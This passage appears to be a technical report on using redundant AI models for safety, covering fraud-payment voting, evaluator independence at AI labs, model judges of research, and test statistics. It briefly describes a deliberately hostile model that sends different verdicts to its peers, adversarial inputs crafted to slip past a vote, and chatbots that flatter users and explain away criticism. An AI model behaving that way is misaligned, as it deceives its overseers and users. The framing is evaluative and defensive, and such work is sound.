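Transferring the Byzantine protocol to AI models could still be a contribution if somebody tested it. An experimenter could take four models from different vendors and make one hostile, so that it approves every bad payment and reports different verdicts to different peers, then compare the protocol with an ordinary voter that counts the same four verdicts and applies the same threshold. If a single firm runs the voter, the two should stop the same payments. Any benefit should appear where several companies share a system without a trusted voter, and a paper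 that limited its claim to that case would be much better.

### A paper that lists its debts first

Chen handles the same problem very differently, acknowledging earlier work in a paragraph headed "What we concede" before listing the paper's contributions. Chen credits finance and ensemble theory with the formula for how much equally correlated members can gain from one another, and Turkmen and colleagues with a version of it for language models. Chen also credits Dekoninck and colleagues with the analysis of perfect routing, in which each question goes to a model that can answer it. Chen describes the statistical tools as standard and claims no new routing method.

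In the related-work section, Chen also credits the ceiling, 1 − β, to Ludmila Kuncheva's "Oracle", an imaginary combiner that is right whenever at least one member is right. Chen calls the proof of the ceiling elementary. The paper's remaining claims to novelty are a confidence bound on how much any vote or router could gain, a proof that pairwise correlations do not determine β, and the measurements.

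Chen also names the closest competitor, a paper in which Turkmen and colleagues fitted the same bell-curve model of shared errors to language models and derived a minimum error rate from it. Chen's data suggest that the bell curve underestimates how often all the models fail together. A sceptic can check that difference by reading the two papers, whereas checking a claim that a design is "radically new" would mean searching an entire field.

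A candid paper can still be wrong about what is new. Chen says that Kuncheva's Oracle needs labels, meaning known correct answers, and that the new bound does not. But the bound starts from a count of the questions that every model got wrong, and counting those requires graded answers. Chen may mean that the system needs no labels once it is in use, but even then the bound differs less from the earlier work than the paper suggests.

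The paper also extends the ceiling to debate, provided that the final answer is one that a member gave. The condition is needed because, in experiments by Du and colleagues, copies that all started with wrong answers sometimes reached the right one through discussion, so a ceiling computed from first answers does not limit a debate.

Chen's related-work section covers routing, ensembles, error correlation and finance, but not reliability engineering. Chen's "common-mode atom", the small share of questions that every model gets wrong, plays much the same role as Littlewood and Rushby's term C for common causes. Engineers have been estimating such terms for decades, and a search for "common-cause failure" would have led to that work.

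### Proposals from engineers outside the field

Engineers from other industries often propose redundancy for AI on online forums. *Hello dear developers. Multi-Layer Self-Verification Architecture* (2026), first posted on OpenAI's developer forum, is typical. Its author works on complex technical systems, not AI research, and points out that critical systems rarely rely on a single decision path. The post proposes eight layers, including one for logical consistency, one for risk, one that challenges the conclusion and one that checks the verification itself. It cites no earlier work and reports no tests.

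The observation behind the post is sound, and it started this field, but the post leaves most of the five elements unspecified. The members are the eight layers. The post calls them independent but does not say what would make them so. If all eight are prompts to the same language model, they share its blind spots. The post also gives no fallback, no guarantee, and no rule for what happens when five layers approve and three object. It is too early to ask whether the design is new, because many different systems would fit the description, and several of them exist.

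The post also suggests that the layers would resist manipulation, because a prompt that misleads one of them would not mislead the rest. Its author could test this by adding the layers one at a time, running them on known attacks, and counting how many attacks each new layer catches that the earlier ones missed. The baseline should be one model asked the same question eight times, since extra computing alone may explain some of the gain.

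*From Pigeons to Protocols* proposes a more ambitious design, with more than 10,000 AI systems that disagree by design, a "synthesis engine" that compares their proposals, and councils of AIs and people that review the results. Its safety argument is that a narrow-minded AI cannot dominate because its peers will contradict it. With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on one task, 10,000 models would amount to only about 2.6 effective votes. If deliberate contradiction lowered the correlation to 0.05, they would amount to about 20. Nearly all the benefit would come from lowering the correlation rather than from the number of models, and the post does not explain how to lower it.

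To its credit, the post describes itself as a thought experiment and lists open questions. One is whether the synthesis engine could pick out a dangerous outlier among so much disagreement, which is closely related to the problem of a majority of cameras outvoting the lone radar module.

LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, rejected the post because it judged that a language model had written it. According to the rejection notice, moderators look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or work that builds on earlier discussion. Only one of these requires a new idea, so an engineer can meet the standard by bringing evidence about an old one.

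### A checklist for apparent breakthroughs

Many such proposals now take shape in long conversations with a chatbot that praises them. In September 2025 a pseudonymous LessWrong user published a checklist for people in this position, eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). Typical warning signs are that the chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough after a long exchange, that the person has never published peer-reviewed research in the area, and that the theory relies on newly coined terms. The checklist has three steps:

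1. **Ask a fresh model.** Use a leading model that has no memory of the project, and give it a document and a neutral prompt. The prompt should ask whether the work is valid and new, without revealing whose it is. Decide beforehand how much weight its answer will carry.
2. **Test a prediction.** State a specific, measurable hypothesis, design an experiment that could refute it, register the prediction and the planned analysis publicly, and then run the experiment.
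3. **Write it up briefly.** Give the simplest version of the claim, with links to the registration, the data and the analysis, and ask politely for feedback.

Someone who receives a critical answer in the first step will want to show it to the chatbot that helped with the idea. That chatbot will probably explain the criticism away, as it did earlier doubts. The new model can also start flattering the person once the conversation reveals what they hope to hear.

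In the second step, the payment firm might register the prediction that a vote of three models will approve at most half as many bad payments as its best single model, on payments that nobody used to choose the models. This is a better claim than "multi-model consensus makes payments safe" because a test could disprove it.

eggsyntax adds that an idea is not wrong merely because a language model helped with it. What counts is whether the idea fits the world.

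#### Objections in the comments

One commenter called the second step the weakest part of the essay because its picture of science is too narrow. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as the old ones. They divide the work, so one person may make a prediction and another may test it. The commenter preferred to ask more broadly that people know the state of the art in the field they want to advance and do the hard work of making an idea useful to other scientists.

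The author agreed with most of this but kept the stricter version. If the checklist included an exception for good science that needs no testable prediction, people misled by a chatbot would assume that it applied to them. That choice seems reasonable for the checklist's intended readers, but requiring a testable prediction is a poor rule for judging redundancy research in general, because some of the best work would fail it. Eckhardt and Lee ran no new experiment when they explained why programs fail together, and their model is still used 40 years later.

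Other commenters objected that the checklist leaves out whether a result matters. One gave the example of a theory that a certain classroom contains 20 people, which is new and can be tested by counting, but is worthless. Another, who reviews conference papers, reported often seeing results that are correct but uninteresting. The author replied that importance is more subjective than validity and so outside the checklist's scope. Someone choosing a safety design has to consider importance, but can make it less subjective by asking how much money the design would save, or how much harm it would prevent, compared with the next best option.

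The most practical objection came from a commenter who recommended asking a model "Is there prior art here?" instead of "Is this novel?", and using a research tool that searches the literature. The commenter argued that models readily call an idea new but tend not to end a long search by reporting that they found nothing, so an empty result is better evidence of novelty than a model's claim that the idea is new.

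Asking about prior art also gives the reader something to check, which a verdict of "novel" does not. The answer is a list of papers, and a person can open them to see whether they exist and contain the idea.

In the comments, one reader tried the checklist's prompt on a deliberately eccentric essay, which claimed that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. Another reader remembered hearing something similar at conferences on ageing, searched for it, and quickly found an article on how ageing may lower the risk of cancer. The search produced a concrete lead, while the verdicts mainly showed which model was the most flattering. The models are now out of date, but this difference between searching for earlier work and asking a model for a verdict still applies.

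### AI models as judges of research ideas

The evidence so far suggests that language models are poor at sorting the dozens of proposals a firm might receive, although they have become very good at some related tasks.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

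This is weak evidence that even the best model has any skill, because there were only 92 pairs. Tossing a coin for every pair would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and Fable 5 was the top scorer among many models. It did better on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions, scoring 69%. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one followed it.

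General ability does not seem to be enough to judge proposals well. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so these results don't reliably show which model judges proposals best.

The human figure also needs some care. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a clear gap between the scores raised it further. The models had no such discussion, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans. Simple conformity between the two people who talked cannot explain the rise, because Baig and colleagues compared each pair's scores with those of a different pair. Their results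 are a good reason to have two people assess and discuss a proposal rather than rely on one expert's first impression.

*TASTE* measures preference, which mixes importance with feasibility. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, looked at something closer to correctness: whether a planned experiment could really test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, removed the results, and used the reviewers' scores for soundness as labels. Twelve models then judged the proposals:

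| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Told to reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

An approval under the standard prompt is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. About 58% of all the proposals were sound, compared with about 63% of those a typical model approved. The stricter prompt raised that share to about 72%, but it also led to the rejection of nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 was the most balanced judge under the standard prompt but rejected every sound proposal under the stricter one, so the verdict may depend more on the prompt's wording than on the proposal.

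The conference's reviewers had seen the full papers, including results that the models could not see, which might make the models look worse than they are. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. A panel of models would probably not help much, because most of the 12 models were too lenient and a majority vote strengthens a shared bias.

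Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed research problems in AI, and had a separate coding agent run the experiments the models designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts to reach the same results. There were only eight tasks, so the margin is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

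If a language model helped to write a proposal, a model from another family should judge it, because model judges tend to favour their own family's output. None of these studies measured how well models recognise novelty itself, which is another reason to use models to find earlier papers rather than to decide whether a design is new.

The firm can therefore have a model search for prior art under the names other fields use, recalculate a proposal's figures, and draft an experiment that might refute it. A person can check each result. Two people who know the payment business should decide whether the problem is worth solving.

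### When an old idea is a contribution

Much of the useful research on redundant AI applies old ideas in new settings. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reused a specification from 1986. Almeida and colleagues applied two models from the 1980s to programs written by language models. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave a simple recipe for ensembles of neural networks, which already existed, and showed that disagreement among the networks could flag unfamiliar inputs. In each case the researchers tested whether the old idea still worked in the new setting.

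An older design may not work when applied to language models, because every such design relies on assumptions about its members. Triple modular redundancy assumes that faults affect one machine at a time, and Castro and Liskov's protocol assumes that members give the same answer to the same request. Applying an older design to language models becomes a contribution when someone identifies such an assumption, measures whether the models satisfy it, and reports the result even if it is disappointing.

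Engineers from outside AI have an advantage here. Someone who has spent years looking for common causes of failure in reactors or aircraft would probably have questioned the Six Sigma Agent's assumption that errors are independent. Such engineers can contribute without proposing a new architecture, and the experiments need not be expensive. Chen puts the cost of the model calls behind the reported results at about $270.

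For the payment firm, an honest claim might read: "Engineers have used two-out-of-three voting since 1962. We measured how often three language models from different companies approve the same forged invoice, and compared their majority vote with the best single model and with calling the supplier." This is more modest than claiming the design is "radically new", but other firms could use the results.

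## Testing a proposed design independently

If the payment firm tests its own voting system, other firms have reason to doubt the findings, because the firm wants a good result. The same is true of a vendor that sells such a system. Either could mislead people without cheating, for example by discarding a test case as ambiguous only after its system got the case wrong, or by stopping the test after a good week. Independent evaluation means testing by people who did not build the system, do not depend on its success and can report what they find.

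### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the evaluation, who chooses the tests, who sees the raw data and who may publish the results. A university team that takes no money from the vendor but receives only a summary of the results can check little more than the arithmetic.

Safety standards require more independence where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows the assessor to be an independent person at the lowest of its four safety levels but requires an independent organisation at the highest. Under ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, the assessor of the most critical functions must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Certification plans for aircraft software also set the required independence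 by level of criticality, according to *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

NASA's independent verification and validation programme distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Its reviewers did not build the software, they decide for themselves what to examine, and the project they review does not control their budget. Such reviewers report mainly to management or a regulator, so customers and the public also need an evaluator who is allowed to publish its findings.

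### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. The terms that followed differ considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, quotes the terms in more detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what that nonprofit laboratory agreed with OpenAI:

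| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Choice of tests | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
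| Raw data | Company laptops and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only narrow categories of information fixed in advance | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information |

METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, and Transluce may say whether removals affected its conclusions. OpenAI sets a stricter limit on results about models it uses only internally, which Transluce cannot publish. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models, but only a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

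OpenAI also let Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, work inside the company. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which do not let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

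In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that this falls far short of the original promise. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's arrangement gives the evaluator more freedom than these terms do.

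An evaluator's behavior is better evidence of its independence than what its contract permits. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR had received non-public material from the company and still published its finding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

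#### Conflicts of interest

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs. It also asks that they have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The forum has published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions.

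Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also soften a report, hoping the company will invite it back. These weaknesses in the rules do not show that any particular evaluation was biased. Some have known remedies, such as the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists among its protocols.

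It is harder to keep assessors from wanting to be invited back while companies choose their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors. Hiring several evaluators is another partial remedy, but they are also a redundant system, and they may all overlook the same problem if they rely on the same donors or hope for jobs at the same companies.

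The payment firm can write most of this into a contract. It would pay a fixed fee in advance, let the evaluator collect the test payments, and hand over every model's verdict on every payment. The evaluator could publish after, say, 30 days, with customers' details removed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI similarly wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when a finding would help thieves, but the contract should limit its length.

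### A test plan

The evaluator should first write down the claim and what would refute it. Apollo Research wants AI companies evaluated this way, by verifying or falsifying their stated safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and wants them to publish the evidence itself. For the payments, a precise claim is easy to write: "Of bad payments like those we received last year, the vote approves fewer than 0.03%, and it delays no more than 0.2% of good ones." Before testing, the evaluator should also fix how many tests to run and how many failures to allow. Otherwise it could keep testing until a lucky run meets the target.

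#### Two baselines

The vote needs to beat its best single member, which the evaluator should pick using a separate set of payments. It also needs to beat one model sampled repeatedly at the same total cost, so that the evaluator does not mistake a gain from extra computing for a gain from diversity. If the three models together cost 5 cents per payment and the best one alone costs 1 cent, the evaluator should compare the vote with the majority of five answers from the best model.

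All the systems should judge the same payments, because the comparison then depends only on the cases where they differ. Suppose that out of 3,000 bad payments, the best single model approves 30 and the vote approves 15, including 12 that both approve. They differ on 21 payments, and the vote is right on 18 of them and the single model on 3. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.15% of the time.

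#### Fresh inputs

The test must use payments that nobody used to build or adjust the system. Paul and colleagues require separate data for development and for qualification, the final check before certification. Developers who know the qualification data may produce a system that does well only on those data, and testers who have seen the development data may also be biased. The test must also prepare inputs exactly as the live system does. If the payment models will read scanned invoices, a test with clean text could miss the errors that scanning introduces.

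A system can do well on average and still do badly in one condition. Paul and colleagues used a small neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. When trained on images from all conditions, it had an average squared error of about 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. A network trained only on morning images did about 45 times worse at night than in the morning. The payment evaluator should therefore report results separately for ordinary forgeries, skilful forgeries, changed account numbers and inflated bills.

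The evaluator also needs adversarial inputs. Someone who knows the design should have a week to write invoices that get past it, revising them after each rejection. The evaluator should report these results in a separate table, because the failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill and is not an estimate of the rate in normal use.

#### What to report

If only one payment in 1,000 is bad, a system that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Besides accuracy, the report should therefore give the co-failure rate, the share of cases in which the system abstained, and the share of good payments it blocked, each with a confidence interval.

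Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes, but this can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose any of three models can veto a payment, each model alone approves 100 of 10,000 bad payments, and models A and B make nearly the same mistakes:

| Models in use | Bad payments approved |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 13 |
| B and C | 14 |
| A and C | 14 |
| A and B | 95 |
| C alone | 100 |

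Removing either A or B alone lets through only one more bad payment, so a firm might conclude that both are useless. If it then removed both, it would let through 87 more. The evaluator should therefore also remove parts in pairs, including whole layers such as the account rule and the clerk's telephone call.

Finally, the evaluator should publish each model's verdict on each payment, because readers cannot tell from totals which mistakes coincided. Real invoices contain personal information, so the public table can use case numbers and brief descriptions. It makes sense to hold back some of the successful attacks for later tests, since thieves can read the report and future models may train on it.

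#### When AI models grade the test

Evaluators often use a panel of AI models to decide which answers were right. Such a panel is itself a redundant system and needs the same tests. Suppose the payment vote fails on 3 of 10,000 bad payments, and the judges wrongly mark 0.5% of its correct verdicts as failures. The report will list about 53 failures, of which about 50 are the judges' mistakes. If the judges instead accept the same forgeries as the payment models, the report may list no failures, which is more dangerous than listing too many.

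The evaluator should first give the panel cases with known answers, including some deliberate failures, and count how often all the judges are wrong on the same case. If the panel does no better than its best judge, the extra judges add cost without improving the results.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose each bad payment gets through with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of n gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

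95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. (The two-sided interval for the co-failure rate gave 3.7/n, because it keeps half of the 5% for the lower end.) If one payment gets through, the 3 becomes 4.7, and if two do, it becomes 6.3:

| Failure rate to show | Bad payments needed, no failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
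| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 16,000 | 21,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

Showing that the payment vote meets its promised failure rate of 0.03% therefore requires testing it on about 10,000 bad payments without a failure. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, 10 million ordinary payments would contain that many, so the evaluator will have to collect known frauds from several firms. The vote's true failure rate also has to be well below 0.03% for it to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.01%, it would pass only 37% of the time.

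Refuting the claim takes far fewer tests than confirming it. The evaluator could test 1,000 bad payments and reject the claim if two or more get through. A vote that really fails 0.03% of the time would be rejected by mistake about 4% of the time. The vote in the example with skilful forgeries, which fails 0.51% of the time, would be rejected about 96% of the time.

The formula requires a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test must reproduce the real environment, that whatever judges the outputs must be correct, and that the future must resemble the past. The last condition fails if thieves change their methods. Test cases must also be distinct. If an evaluator makes 10,000 invoices from 50 templates and the models treat all invoices from one template alike, the test amounts to 50 trials, and the upper limit is 6%.

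### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates so low that confirming them would take three billion tests, more than anyone could run on bad payments. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing one copy until then would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

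Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. On that trend, reaching the target would mean removing about 17 faults, and finding the last one would take 42 years even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use.

Redundancy could reduce the testing a system needs, but only if its versions fail independently. Suppose three versions run once a second, a voter compares their outputs, and each version fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million, yet engineers only need to test each version to one in a million, which is much easier. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the same three versions could have a system failure probability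 anywhere from zero to about 1%.

The exact formula for a two-out-of-three vote shows why:

P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

The system fails at least as often as any pair of versions fails together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion times, engineers would have to show that every pair fails together less often than that, which takes as much testing as the whole system would. If they assume that the versions fail independently, they can instead measure each version's failure rate, which is higher and easier to test, and multiply the rates for each pair. But this assumes an answer to the question they need to test, which is how often the versions fail together.

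A long test without joint failures does not prove that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. No feasible experiment can confirm independence where failures must be extremely rare, although experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can refute it where failures are fairly common.

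The payment vote is one of the easier designs to test. If the firm knows only that each model approves 1% of bad payments, the majority's failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5%. But the firm can measure that rate directly with 10,000 test payments, while a vendor that promises one failure in a billion cannot check its figure this way.

### What an assurance argument adds

Aircraft makers meet such targets by combining testing with an assurance case, which sets out claims about a system, the evidence for each claim, and the reasoning that connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this reduces the testing needed. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n hours without one. If a thorough examination of the design has already made assessors 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same n hours can support a prediction of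 about 10n more failure-free hours.

Assessors can then proceed in stages. An aircraft type that needs a billion safe hours over its lifetime might need only 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. Predicting safety for that year takes about 10,000 hours of testing, and each year's experience supports the next year's prediction. The method exposes early passengers to more risk than later ones, and it fails if conditions change.

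Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a machine-learning component well enough to justify such confidence in it. The payment firm could perhaps justify that confidence in the few lines of code that check account numbers, but not in the three models.

Paul and colleagues tried to build an assurance argument for an AI system. Their example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the middle of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and each wing feed three separate units, each with a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. The flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the researchers assigned the system to level A, the strictest.

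The argument has to establish three properties, which also apply to the payments:

| Property | What must be true | In the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements match what people need | "Bad payment" includes a real supplier's inflated bill, not only a thief's account |
| Correctness | The system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions | The vote passes tests on payments that nobody used to develop it |
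| Innocuity | Nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect | No model can move money or change the list of verified accounts |

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot trace each part of the network to a requirement. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to a dangerous failure and require a defence against each. For example, the network could give a wrong estimate for an ordinary image unlike any in its training data. The unit cannot detect this error, so the defence comes later, in the flight management system, which must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

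Writing the defence down exposes its weaknesses. The alarm sounds only if all three networks disagree, so it stays silent when two make the same wrong estimate. The networks are not required to differ, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. In the version without a human supervisor, an alarm is also not enough, because something still has to steer the aircraft. Paul and colleagues chose redundancy as a simple illustration, so these gaps do not refute their general approach. They also list open questions, including how to quantify a network's failure probability and how to detect its failures in operation.

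The argument therefore shows a reviewer which premises need evidence, such as how often images from two cameras cause their networks to make the same error, but it does not show that the runway system is safe. If a vendor presents only an accuracy figure, the reviewer has to guess what those premises are.

### Questions to ask about a proposal

1. What failure rate does the proposal claim, on what kind of input, and what result would refute it?
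2. Which part of the design is new, and how have the older parts failed before?
3. Who paid for the tests, who chose them, who saw the raw data, and who could publish?
4. Did anyone use the test inputs to build or adjust the system?
5. How many distinct inputs did the evaluator test, and is the claimed failure rate below 3 divided by that number?
6. Did anyone count how often members were wrong together, or does the figure come from multiplying their separate error rates?
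7. Does the system beat its best single member?
8. Does it beat one model sampled repeatedly at the same cost?
9. How does it do on hard inputs and against an attacker who knows the design?
10. How often does it abstain or raise a false alarm, and what does each case cost?
11. What do the members share: a base model, training data, instructions, a sensor?
12. How many hostile members can it tolerate, and can one of them block everything?
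13. What happens when someone removes each member, each layer and each pair?
14. If AI models graded the test, how often were they all wrong on cases with known answers?
15. What does the system do when its members disagree, and is that safe?
16. How would anyone discover a failure in use, and how soon?
17. Where can a reader get the table of every member's verdict on every input?
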